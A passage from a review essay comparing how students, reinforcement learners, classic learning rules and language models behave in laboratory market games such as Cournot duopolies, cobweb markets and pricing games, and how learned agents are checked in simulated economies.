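Many participants did adopt it, but fewer as time went on. Adoption averaged 53% under outsourcing and fell by about five points a match. It was 29 points higher when people could override the algorithm, and fell more slowly. The average market prices that follow from the researchers' regressions are:

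| Group | Match 1 | Match 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Outsourcing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendation | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the fifth match, people without an algorithm were colluding better than people who had access to one.

Under outsourcing, prices stayed at 4 whenever both firms delegated, but both did so in only about a quarter of markets after the first match. In about half, only one firm delegated. In 35% of those markets, the human rival used the same cycle of undercutting and resetting that Werner had seen, and the delegating firm earned an average of 21 per round, compared with 90 when the rival didn't use the cycle. Participants who had delegated and then lost most of the market every other round had good reason not to delegate again, and as fewer firms delegated, fewer pairs formed that would have colluded perfectly.

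The undercutters gave up about 15 points a round to take roughly 105 from their rival. Normann and colleagues attribute this to a wish to outperform the other player, since participants had practised against the algorithm and knew it was built to be hard to exploit. Holt's duopolists, who gave up a cent to hold down a rival's profit, look similar. But Normann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Duffy and co-authors in which people deviated too often against a robot they fully understood. Some of the undercutting was probably poor play, because spite can't explain those deviations when no other person's earnings were at stake.

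Recommendations failed for a different reason. After any deviation, the algorithm recommends a price of 1 to both firms, and it recommends 4 again only once both have charged 1. Participants overrode a recommendation of 1 with a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time. If one participant charged 3 to restore cooperation while the other charged 1, the algorithm treated this as another deviation and continued the punishment. Punishments that should have lasted one round lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 when only one firm used the algorithm. Participants also undercut recommendations of 4, by an average of 2.2. As a result, the average price was about 2.5 even when both firms had adopted the algorithm.

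An algorithm that punishes for exactly one round colludes well with a copy of itself because the copy always responds as the strategy requires. People don't reliably respond that way, even when the correct response is already filled in on the screen.

### What carries over to PPO

The prisoner's dilemma comparison, Werner's market and the delegation experiment all used Q-learning. The human results can be reused in any comparison with PPO, and so can the design, since a PPO agent could train on the same twelve dilemmas. Its strategy would be easier to study because its policy gives a probability of cooperating in each of the four situations, so researchers wouldn't need to force it to make mistakes.

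The early pressure to defect should also carry over to PPO, because untrained PPO agents choose almost at random too. The later return to cooperation probably won't carry over, because it depends on how Q-learners store values. They return to cooperating when the stored value of defecting falls below an old, rarely updated value for cooperating. PPO stores no value for each action, and once its probability of cooperating is close to zero, it hardly ever samples cooperation and so has little chance to learn it again. PPO should therefore cooperate less than Q-learning, as it did in Deng and colleagues' pricing games.

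But the prediction is unreliable, because the PPO agents that Friedrich and colleagues trained raised their prices as they explored less. They undercut a rival who charged more but did little to punish a price cut, which makes them more forgiving than the usual human strategies.

PPO's results also depend on whether it can pick any price in a range or must pick from a fixed list. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran each algorithm 50 times in each market. In a market where the cheapest firm takes every customer, it found competitive pricing in 46% of PPO's runs with a range of prices and in none with a fixed list. With soft actor-critic, another method that trains a policy directly, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found cooperative prices in some runs after about 50,000 periods. That is faster than Q-learning, but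 it would still take more than five years if prices changed hourly.

The finding that algorithms learn win-shift-lose-shift is the least likely to carry over to PPO, because it depends on how the values in a Q-table change over time and on two learners switching at about the same time. Parameter sharing might still produce the strategy in PPO, because two agents that share a network change their behaviour together unless the network learns to treat them differently.

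## Simpler learning rules and language models on the same experiments

Economists were writing learning rules to describe people long before PPO existed. They wanted a rule that makes the choices a student in an experiment would make, mistakes included, and changes them about as quickly, whereas an engineer wants an agent that earns as much as possible. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) reviews how well the main rules match laboratory data. More recently, researchers have given similar experiments to language models, which can play a market game from written instructions without any training on it.

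### Repeating what paid

The economists Roth and Erev published one of the best-known rules in 1995. A player keeps a number for each action, called its propensity, and picks each action with a probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of them all. The propensities start out equal. When the player chooses an action and earns x, the rule changes every propensity:

new propensity = (1 − φ) × old propensity + w × (x − lowest possible payoff).

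The weight w is 1 − ε for the action the player chose and ε/(N − 1) for each of the others. The parameter φ makes old experience fade, and ε gives a little of the reward to actions the player didn't choose. A third parameter, the sum of the starting propensities, sets how much early payoffs count. As the total of the propensities grows, each new payoff matters less, so learning is fast at first and then slows, as psychologists have found in people.

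Like the Roth–Erev rule, PPO makes an action more likely after it has earned a high reward. But PPO also credits an action with later rewards, so it can learn to give up profit now for more later. The Roth–Erev rule counts only the payoff from the current round. It also keeps a single propensity for each action, rather than a separate one for each situation, so it can't represent a strategy such as matching a rival's price cut. It learns from the same few dozen rounds that the students play, while Evans and Ganesh trained PPO for 500 batches of simulated play.

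This crude rule predicts some experiments well. Roth and Erev applied it to three games in which the theoretical equilibrium gives one player nearly all the gains. People approach that equilibrium in two of the games but not in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. The simulated players did the same. Erev and Roth (1998) found that in repeated games where both players randomise in equilibrium, the rule came closer to people's choices than the equilibrium did. Duffy and Feltovich (1999) tested the rule more strictly by simulating two games before running the experiment. They also let players learn from the payoffs they saw others earn, and the simulations predicted the effect of watching others very well.

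The rule fails in a simpler experiment. Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998) gave people a choice between an option that succeeded 70% of the time and one that succeeded 30% of the time. People learned to prefer the better option more slowly when success paid 4 and failure 0 than when success paid 2 and failure −2. The rule predicts no difference because it subtracts the lowest payoff, which turns both versions into 4 and 0. Erev and co-authors fixed this by subtracting a moving average of past payoffs instead, which makes the rule a little more like PPO, whose value function does a similar job.

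Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly results would be hard to reproduce with the original rule, which adds to a quantity's propensity the profit it earned minus the lowest possible payoff. That payoff is −5.12 cents, when both firms produce 32, so against a rival producing 20 the rule adds 21.12 to the propensity for 20 and 20.12 to the propensity for 15. If the 25 propensities start at 4 each and φ and ε are zero, the first quantity a firm tries goes from a 4% chance of being chosen to between 17% and 21%. Across many such firms, 20 would be at most about a tenth more common than 15 after 22 rounds. Each firm would tend to repeat its early choices, and the quantities chosen across all firms would form a low, broad hump. That fits the students' scatter but not their tall peak at 20. The students had a printed profit table, whereas the rule uses only profits the firm has already received.

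A merger experiment gives some support to the idea that people judge profits against what they are used to. Huck and co-authors (2002) had two firms in a Cournot market merge halfway through the session. In theory, such a merger lowers the two firms' combined profit. In Fouraker and Siegel's triopoly, for example, two firms together earn 18 cents in equilibrium, but would earn only 16 if they merged and faced the third firm in a duopoly. In the experiment, the merged firms produced much more than the others and came close to their old combined profit, while the other firms cut back. Huck and co-authors attribute this to the profits players had come to expect before the merger.

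### Copying the most profitable rival

Arifovic and colleagues summarise how, in theory, the outcome of a Cournot market depends on which simple learning rule its firms follow. Firms that choose best replies reach the Nash equilibrium. Firms that imitate the most successful firm reach the competitive outcome, as Vega-Redondo showed in 1997. Firms that learn by trial and error end up colluding.

Imitators drive their own profits to zero because the firm that produces most also earns most. If both firms in the duopoly produce 20 and one of them tries 25, it earns 15 cents and its rival earns 12. The rival copies it, and then each earns 10. This can go on until both produce 30 and the price is zero. If one firm then goes back to 25, it earns 5 and its rival earns 6, so the rival doesn't copy the cut.

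Imitation explains much of what people do early on. It fits the fully informed triopolies that ended near or above a total of 60, and the first 50 rounds of the long experiment by Friedman and colleagues, but not the later rounds, which trial and error describes better. People also don't seem to fall back on imitation when a game is hard to work out. When Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) made best replies harder to find by varying the payoff information and the time allowed, output did not rise much.

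### Genetic algorithms in the cobweb market

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones from those that did well. Arifovic (1994) used one to model the producers in a cobweb market and was the first, according to Duffy, to compare such a simulation directly with human subjects. In one version, each firm had 30 candidate quantities, written as strings of zeros and ones, and picked one at random each period. The algorithm copied more profitable candidates more often, then swapped segments between pairs of strings and flipped a few digits at random. In a last step, called election, it compared each pair of new strings with the two they came from and kept the best two of the four.

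People traded in a stable market, where naive forecasting would converge, and an unstable one, where it would not. They got close to the equilibrium in both, but quantities and prices varied more, and for longer, in the unstable market. The genetic algorithm did the same, and its prices were significantly more volatile in the unstable market. Its behaviour therefore changes in the same direction as people's when supply becomes steeper, which Evans and Ganesh did not test for PPO.

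However, the algorithm settles down more than people do. In the unstable market, its average quantity was very close to the equilibrium of 14 after period 10, while the human average was not. A likely reason is election, which blocks any new quantity that would have earned less than the ones it came from, so random changes stop disturbing the market. People can't filter their ideas that reliably.

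### Two models fitted to Cournot play

Individual evolutionary learning applies a similar method to a single player. In the version by Arifovic and colleagues, each firm has a set of candidate quantities. After every round, each candidate has a 3% chance of being replaced by a random one, usually close by. The model then calculates what every candidate would have earned in that round and refills the set by repeatedly drawing two candidates and usually keeping the better one. The firm picks its next quantity from the set, favouring candidates that would have done well. Unlike a Roth–Erev player, the firm learns from the profits other quantities would have earned, as a student with a profit table or calculator can.

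Arifovic and colleagues also give the firms feelings about each other's profits. A firm's score is

own profit + β × average profit − γ × (amount by which own profit falls short of the average).

Retaliatory firms have a positive γ and β = 0. In Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly, a selfish firm facing a rival that produces 25 would produce 17 or 18. With γ = 1, it would produce 22, because both firms sell at the same price and the smaller one can catch up only by producing more.

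They fitted the model to a 100-round experiment with three firms by Offerman and co-authors (2002). When firms saw only the price and total output, selfish firms alone explained the data. When firms also saw each rival's quantity, the best mix was 80% selfish and 20% cooperative. When they saw profits as well, it was 20% cooperative, 40% retaliatory and 40% firms that started selfish and changed in response to how their profits compared with the others'. The model assumes that these are types of people, but the mix changed with the information firms saw. The fitted values are also extreme. In the last case, γ ranged from 0 to 50 among retaliatory firms, so an average one minded falling a point behind 25 times as much as losing a point of profit.

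Next, they fixed these values and predicted play with two, three and four firms before running the new experiment. The model correctly predicted that output would centre on the Nash equilibrium when firms saw only totals, and that full feedback would make three or four firms more competitive. It was wrong about pairs with full feedback, predicting that they would be more likely to collude or compete fiercely than to play Nash, when real pairs rarely colluded.

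*A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* focuses on how players reason about each other. Its level-0 players adjust to past play, while higher-level players revise their beliefs about how deeply their rivals reason and choose a best reply to those beliefs. Both kinds of learning were significant in a number-guessing game, but only belief revision mattered in an auction and only adjustment to past play mattered in a Cournot game.

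This may be partly because choices in the Cournot game reveal little about how deeply people reason. If level-0 firms start by choosing at random, firms at every higher level produce 20 in a duopoly. In a triopoly, the higher levels alternate between 10 and 20, like firms that move straight to their best replies. The data could therefore contain both deep and shallow reasoners that the model has little chance of telling apart.

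### Language models as price forecasters

A different approach is to hand the instructions to a language model and let it play. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, did this with a forecasting experiment that Heemeijer and co-authors had run with people in 2009. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods. In the negative-feedback market, which works like a cobweb, the price was

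(20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

In the positive-feedback market, which works more like a stock market, it was

(20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

Both markets have a steady state of 60, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The agents were copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and their instructions specified which kind of market they were in. At every step they received all past prices and their own past forecasts, along with their reasoning from the last one, three or five steps. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The table shows results with a memory of three steps and the highest temperature.

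| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Settled within about 10 periods | Large swings that did not always settle |
| GPT-3.5 | Oscillated for about 25 periods | Large, slow swings that did not settle |
| GPT-4 | Settled in 10–15 periods | Quickly steady, slightly above 60 |

The agents reproduced the main contrast between the two markets. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much of the latest price change each forecaster projected forward. On average, people projected 67% of the change under positive feedback and none of it under negative feedback. GPT-4 came close to both figures, and GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did.

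The agents varied less than people. In the positive-feedback markets, some people anchored on the last price and others adjusted their forecasts gradually, but no cluster of agents anchored on the last price. The results also depended on the length of the agents' memory, a setting that has no human counterpart. With a memory of one step, GPT-4 did not converge in either market. The agents' explanations did not always match their forecasts. In one GPT-3.5 market, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further and then lowered its forecast by 2.5, which ended the boom.

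The negative-feedback market is a cobweb whose ratio of supply slope to demand slope corresponds to −0.95, close to the −0.87 of the stable market in the 2003 experiment. So GPT-4 matched people in a market where rational expectations matches them almost as well. The strongly unstable market that Evans and Ganesh used would be a much harder test.

### Newer models and bubbles

Both GPT versions date from late 2023. In *Machine Spirits*, an overlapping team (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, though not in a cobweb market. They used a positive-feedback asset market from a 2008 experiment in which people had to forecast two periods ahead. Participants can calculate the asset's value, 60, from the dividend and interest rate in the instructions. The team counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Each row below averages over separate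 markets of six identical forecasters. The last column is the share of forecasters whose errors were systematically biased.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 | 40% |
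| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – | 0% |

Qwen3-14B came closer to people overall than rational expectations did, but its bubbles grew faster and burst more slowly than human ones. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model good enough to extrapolate a trend but not good enough to work out the true value. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched its reasoning off. The explanation doesn't easily account for o3, a capable reasoning model that formed a bubble in every market.

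The models also played differently when mixed with other models. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini-3-Flash stopped predicting 60, began predicting what the others would predict, and earned more than the Qwen copies. Its forecasts made the bubbles sharper. A market with six different models produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs. Which model resembles people therefore depends partly on the other models in the market, just as PPO's prices depend on its opponent.

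### Right direction, too little spread

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested 11 language models on nine published experiments about inventories, supply chains, auctions, queues and forecasting. They checked whether each model reproduced the original findings, such as managers ordering too little of a high-profit product. They also compared the distribution of each model's answers with the human one using the Wasserstein distance, which is smaller when the answers are closer.

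Larger models usually reproduced the findings, and the best reproduced seven of the nine. Experiments with several interacting agents were harder. Only two of the 11 models reproduced the finding that sharing inventory information steadies people's orders in a four-stage supply-chain game, and none fully reproduced a queueing experiment.

In the forecasting experiment, a perfectly rational forecaster would adjust by 94% of the latest error in an unstable environment. People adjusted by 89%, and GPT-4 by 33%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because both adjusted too little, but GPT-4's shortfall was about 12 times as large as people's.

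Every model got the spread of answers wrong, repeating a few values where people's choices ranged widely. For one of the strongest models, too little (or too much) variation accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four of the nine experiments. Asking the model to reason step by step mostly moved its average and did little to improve the spread. Adjusting the temperature and related settings helped more consistently. PPO had the same problem in the Cournot game. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) also found it in auctions, where people set reserve prices anywhere from 0 to 100 and the models never went above 80.

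Raising a language model's temperature makes its choices more varied, but that alone doesn't reproduce how people's choices change over a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of one model family under 360 combinations of settings. In a ten-round public goods game, people start by contributing around half their tokens and then give less and less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that a model adopts a level of reasoning based on the type of game and keeps it, without revising its beliefs during play. This is the opposite of the Bayesian level-k result for people in Cournot markets.

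Language models play closer to the equilibrium than people do in some experiments, but not in all. Teo describes a study by Alekseenko and co-authors (2025) of a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, so the equilibrium is zero. People guessed around 37 and frontier models around 18. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices, people usually reach the competitive price within a few trading periods. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models converge to that price less well than markets of people do.

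### Language models as Cournot firms

Studies of language models in oligopolies mostly lack human players. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of 15 comparisons with people in strategic games, notes that its oligopoly study had only a theoretical benchmark. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) also has only a theoretical benchmark. Its firms choose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. Each firm sees its own history, the price and total output, but not the formulas behind them.

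GPT-4 reached the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always played Nash and in all three against one that always chose a best reply. When it played a copy of itself in nine runs of 300 periods, output fell to as little as half the Nash level, and prices averaged between 110% and more than 180% of the Nash price. With five GPT-4 firms of unequal size, average prices were 12% to 32% above Nash. The four larger firms restricted output while the smallest overproduced. Replacing the two largest firms with programs that always chose a best reply brought prices almost back to Nash.

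Deshpande and Jacobson call this deliberate collusion, but neither of their two arguments is strong. The first is that the agents chose nearly optimal investments, so they could evidently optimise. But investing the maximum was almost always best whatever a firm produced, so investment was the easier decision. The second is that output would have reached the Nash level within about three rounds if both firms had switched to best replies at any point. That is a fact about the market, and it would also be true of two firms that restricted output out of habit.

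Still, the outcome is probably more collusive than human play at a similar stage. People with similar feedback stayed close to Nash in Arifovic and colleagues' 100-round markets. The comparison is rough because the demand curves and the number of rounds differ.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained language models by reinforcement learning and then checked whether their high prices depended on punishment. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next move in the copy with its move in the original. Most of their runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in the logit pricing game popularised by Calvano and co-authors. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is related to PPO but compares an action's result with the average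 result of a group of sessions, here eight with the same random draws, instead of with a value function's prediction.

The table shows how each version played against a copy of itself. On the price scale, 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Training opponent | Price level | Response to a rival's 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13 | None |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | None |
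| A rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | None |
| A rival that keeps undercutting | 1.16 | Matches the cut in full |

Before training, the model charged so much that it earned only 13% of the Nash profit. After fifty iterations of self-play, it charged close to the Nash price. But it had learned to add a fixed markup of half a unit to cost, which happens to be close to the Nash markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the model still added half a unit.

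Training against the other two rivals produced the same high price and nearly the same profit, about 1.5 times the Nash level, but for different reasons. The model trained against a copycat learned that undercutting was unprofitable but never learned to punish it, so a firm could profit by undercutting the model. The model trained against a cheater matched price cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. PPO gave similar results in three runs.

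Tran and Yu point out that these high prices, at twice the firm's cost, were a round number just above the monopoly price. Unlike a PPO agent, a language model can favour round numbers as people do, so it might reproduce the students' peaks at 15, 20 and 25 without a researcher building them into its prior.

None of the language models learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater, although it would have earned more than matching. In each of nine runs, the model tried the price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When the researchers forced the price war into a tenth of the model's answers, the model learned it every time, but mostly used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. Tabular Q-learning learned the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience.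 People in the repeated prisoner's dilemma retaliated after at most about 15 matches, so they probably had the habit before the experiment.

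## Learned agents in simulated economies

Economists cannot rerun a national economy in a laboratory, so they often use agent-based models to study a tax or a credit squeeze. Researchers have started to replace some of the hand-written rules in these models with learned policies. *Economic World Model* (2026) cites examples in household saving, pricing and taxation. These simulated economies usually have no matching experiment with people, so their builders have to check the agents in other ways.

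The checks that learned agents need depend on whether they are meant to find an equilibrium or to describe people. According to Rawat, the training code can be the same for both, and only the claim about the result differs. A solver succeeds if it reaches the equilibrium, but agents that reach it may describe people poorly, as plain PPO did in the laboratory market games.

### Why replace written rules?

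Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, find economists' resistance to alternatives to full rationality understandable, since a modeller who gives it up has infinitely many deviations to choose from. With a learning agent, the modeller only has to choose its reward, what it observes and which actions it can take. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, argue that choosing a reward is easier than programming detailed rules.

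Learned agents still require some arbitrary choices, such as the exploration schedule, which can determine whether agents in pricing games compete or collude. *EconAI* (2026) adds that learned agents need data and computing power that are hard to get at the scale of a whole economy.

Learning agents can also respond when a government changes its policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change along with policy, so a model with fixed rules is not valid for predicting the effects of a new policy. For example, if simulated households always save a tenth of their income, the simulation will show that a tax on savings has no effect on the share they save.

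The ADAGE framework, by Evans and colleagues, has two layers. The outer layer sets features of the economy, such as tax rates, and agents in the inner layer observe those features and learn how to behave under different settings. The outer layer also learns. In one example it searched for tax rates that maximise households' welfare, and households did much better than in an economy without the policy. In another it adjusted how rational the simulated forecasters in a cobweb market were until their prices resembled those in the experiment by Hommes and colleagues. This second exercise was possible because the experiment had recorded prices from student participants. There is no such record of people living under the simulated tax system, where the households simply maximise their rewards.

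### Why keep them?

Learned agents reintroduce the optimising behaviour that many agent-based modellers wanted to avoid. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) emphasise that agent-based models can relax the assumptions of standard economics.

Simple rules may also match or outperform more sophisticated ones. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2020) gave the firms in an agent-based economy less naive ways of forming expectations, and neither the firms nor the economy did better. In an earlier version of the paper, firms that kept re-estimating a statistical forecasting rule made less accurate forecasts and considerably worsened the economy's performance. Technology keeps changing in this economy and its structure sometimes changes abruptly, so a rule fitted to the past can go out of date. Dosi and colleagues suggest that quick,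 robust rules of thumb may be the rational response to such an environment.

### Learning firms among rule-followers

Brusatin and colleagues started from an existing agent-based model with 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machinery, and a bank. After each period, a consumer-goods firm compares its price with the market average and its output with demand, then makes one change:

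| | Price below average | Price at or above average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Raise the price | Produce more |
| Unsold goods | Produce less | Cut the price |

They then had tabular Q-learners control between 1 and 20 of the 100 firms. Each learner observes the same two comparisons, rounded to a grid, and can change its price and output together. Its reward is its inflation-adjusted profit, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. It trains on 100 simulated histories of 5,000 periods each, a total of half a million periods of the same economy, before the researchers test it.

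The learners' strategies depended on how many firms each shopper visited before buying. When shoppers compared only two firms, a single learner produced very little and charged very high prices, because some shoppers would still buy from it. Brusatin and colleagues call this market power. When shoppers compared five firms, a single learner kept its price just below its competitors' and sold far more than they did, which they call dumping. Several learners in the same market behaved differently from a single learner, and their behavior also depended on whether they shared one Q-table or had one each. The accompanying table covers markets in which shoppers compared five firms.

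| Learners | Q-table | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Shared | Dumping |
| 3 or more | Shared | Moderate output at about the market price |
| 3 | Separate | Dumping |
| From 4 | Separate | Some dump, others charge about the market price |
| From 15 | Separate | As above, plus a group that uses market power |

Learners with separate tables earned more on average, because a few firms can profit from dumping when the rest do something else.

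With any number of learners, total output was higher than in the original model. It was highest with 7, 10 or 15 learners sharing a table, and 20 brought no further gain. The effect on stability depended on the strategy. One or two dumping firms made output more volatile than in the original model, because they pushed rule-following firms towards bankruptcy. Three or more learners with a shared table made it less volatile. When all households suddenly became 30% more inclined to spend, those economies also met the extra demand sooner and with less inflation.

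Brusatin and colleagues say the rise in output is unsurprising because profit-seeking firms have more reason to expand production. That explanation fits dumping, but in the market with five learners, the example firm they show typically sold less than a rule-following firm. Avoiding bankruptcy may explain the rise better in that case, since rule-following firms sometimes fail and recover slowly, while the learners learned to avoid failing. Brusatin and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

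The success of dumping depends partly on the rule the other firms follow. Firms with below-average prices cut production instead of retaliating when a learner takes their customers. People in Holt's Cournot experiments sometimes gave up profit to limit a rival's profit, and dumping might not be profitable against such firms. Brusatin and colleagues also attribute the success of three separate dumping firms to subtle tacit coordination, but they didn't test this by forcing one firm to deviate and watching the others. Other researchers who ran this test in pricing experiments found that apparent collusion had little to do with punishment.

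These results don't necessarily contradict those of Dosi and colleagues. The learners train for a very long time in an economy whose rules never change, which is where optimisation should do best. A more demanding test would change the economy's structure after training, then compare the learners with the rule-followers.

### Learning households in a textbook economy

Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an economy of learning households, called MARL-BC, that turns into well-known models when they simplify it. The starting point is the real business cycle (RBC) model, in which random changes in productivity cause booms and slumps. Each household has wealth from wages, returns on its capital and the capital that hasn't worn out. Every period it chooses what fraction of its wealth to consume and how much to work in the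 next period. Its reward is

log(consumption) + b × log(1 − labour),

where b is the weight on leisure.

If there is one household and its capital wears out completely every period, the best choices have exact formulas. Capital earns a share α = 0.36 of output, and the household's discount factor is β = 0.95. It should save αβ, or 34.2%, of its wealth and consume the other 65.8%. With b = 5, it should spend

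(1 − α)/(1 − α + b(1 − αβ)) = 0.163

of its time working. The learner came close to the reference values after about 10,000 steps. Gabriele and colleagues print the labour formula with the shares of capital and labour swapped, which gives 0.155. A household that worked 0.155 of its time would be only about as badly off as one that gave up 0.13% of its consumption, so training gives it little reason to find the exact optimum. The profits in Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly were similarly flat around 20.

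When only 2.5% of capital wears out each period, there is no exact formula. The learner's choices and its response to a productivity shock agreed with those from Dynare, the software economists normally use for such models.

Gabriele and colleagues also trained 20 households on a harder 1998 model by Krusell and Smith, in which many initially identical households face a risk of unemployment while the economy moves between good and bad times. As in the original, next period's total capital could be predicted from this period's with a straight line, and households consumed a smaller fraction of their wealth as they got richer. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has equal wealth and 1 if one household owns everything, was 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the original. Montagnani and colleagues have since reproduced the main features with PPO and 100,000 households. They also cut the training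 time for 500 households from about seven hours to 36 seconds.

Once the learners have passed these tests, researchers change the economy in ways that make it hard to solve with standard methods. Gabriele and colleagues gave households different returns on capital, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.33 with mild differences and 0.61 with large ones. The textbook solutions no longer apply to these economies, so trust in the results depends on how well the learners did in the simpler cases. Gabriele and colleagues note that proving convergence for independent learners of this kind is still an open problem.

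### Recovering a known solution

This check can show that an algorithm fails to optimise. In MARL-BC, for example, PPO earned less than soft actor-critic, the method Gabriele and colleagues chose for their multi-household runs. But because the known solution is optimal behaviour, the check can't identify agents that optimise where people don't. In the capacity allocation game, PPO would pass by ordering 100 units, far more than most students did.

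Parts of the check don't even require optimisation. Suppose every household in the Krusell–Smith economy saved 85% of its wealth whatever happened. Next period's capital would then be

0.85 × (output + 0.975 × capital).

With many households, this is almost exactly a straight line over the range where capital moves, with one line for good times and another for bad. Average capital would settle around 12.6, close to the 13 that Montagnani and colleagues' learners reached. The habitual savers' failure would show only in individual choices. The learners consumed about 40% of their wealth when poor and 11% when rich, whereas the habitual savers would always consume 15%.

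The AI Economist (Zheng and co-authors, 2022), as described by Rawat, applies the same approach to tax design. A planner learns a tax schedule while simulated workers learn how to respond. In a one-step economy where the best schedule is known, the planner found that schedule. In a richer economy with four workers, its schedule scored 8% higher on one measure of welfare than a baseline based on the known formula, and skilled workers learned to shift income over time to avoid tax. The first result shows that the planner can optimise, but it is not evidence that real taxpayers would avoid tax to the same extent.

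### Searching for profitable deviations

When no solution is known, researchers can check whether any agent would gain by changing its strategy. This check matters because, as Rawat points out, a claim of convergence in this literature usually means only that training stopped changing the policy.

Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, use a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

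1. Give each type of agent one starting strategy, simulate the economy and record the payoffs.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the small game made up of the strategies found so far.
3. For each type in turn, train a new strategy by PPO while the others keep playing that equilibrium.
4. Add the new strategies to the game, simulate the new combinations and go back to step 2.

Dwarakanath and colleagues trained one type of agent at a time, so that its environment didn't change while it learned. They ran eight rounds in an economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government, and compared the outcome with independent PPO. They measured total regret, the sum of the most each agent could gain by switching strategy while the others kept theirs.

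PSRO brought total regret close to zero, but regret was also small under independent PPO, where the government's was 0.06% of its payoff. The two economies were still quite different. Under independent PPO, the households worked similar hours and taxes were high. Under PSRO, the less skilled household worked longer than the other, and the government raised about the same revenue at lower tax rates. Low regret is therefore not enough to predict which of several outcomes will occur.

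Regret also depends on which alternatives the researchers test, and Dwarakanath and colleagues tested only the strategies that the two methods had produced. In Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly, a firm that produces 15 units against a rival producing 15 earns 18 cents. If the only alternative tested is 10 units, which earns 14 cents, the firm's regret is zero. If 22 units is also tested, its regret is 2.24 cents.

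Even with a full list, this check favours optimisers over people. In the capacity allocation game, two retailers who both order 100 have no regret. If both order 70, as typical students do, each has a regret of about 25 points because ordering more would have earned more. The check would therefore accept PPO's behaviour and reject the students'.

### Matching aggregate statistics

Of these checks, only comparing the simulation with real data could reveal that people don't optimise, but a simulation can easily pass it for the wrong reason. Dwarakanath and colleagues confirmed that consumption falls when prices rise and that interest rates rise with inflation. But shoppers who always spent the same amount of money, without optimising anything, would also buy less at higher prices. The simulated central bank earns its reward partly by keeping inflation on target, so the rise in interest rates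 is weak evidence of how households behave.

Adjusting a free parameter can also hide a wrong assumption about how households behave. Wealth in the simulated Krusell–Smith economy was far too equal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.20, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in most advanced economies. By varying how much households' returns on capital differed, Montagnani and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.72. Differences in returns are a real cause of inequality, and the distribution of returns also looked plausible. But the households were optimising at every setting, so if some real inequality arises because people save too little or out of habit, this procedure would attribute it to differences in returns.

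In MARL-BC, households that earn no return on capital learn to spend almost everything they have. Real people may do the same because they are impatient or pay little attention to saving. The difference matters for policy because a savings subsidy would probably lead retrained learners to save more, but might not change the behaviour of people with a fixed habit.

Aggregate data sometimes distinguish an optimiser from human players. The students' volatile prices in the cobweb market showed that PPO did not behave like them, but the same prices would not have ruled out forecasters who chose at random.

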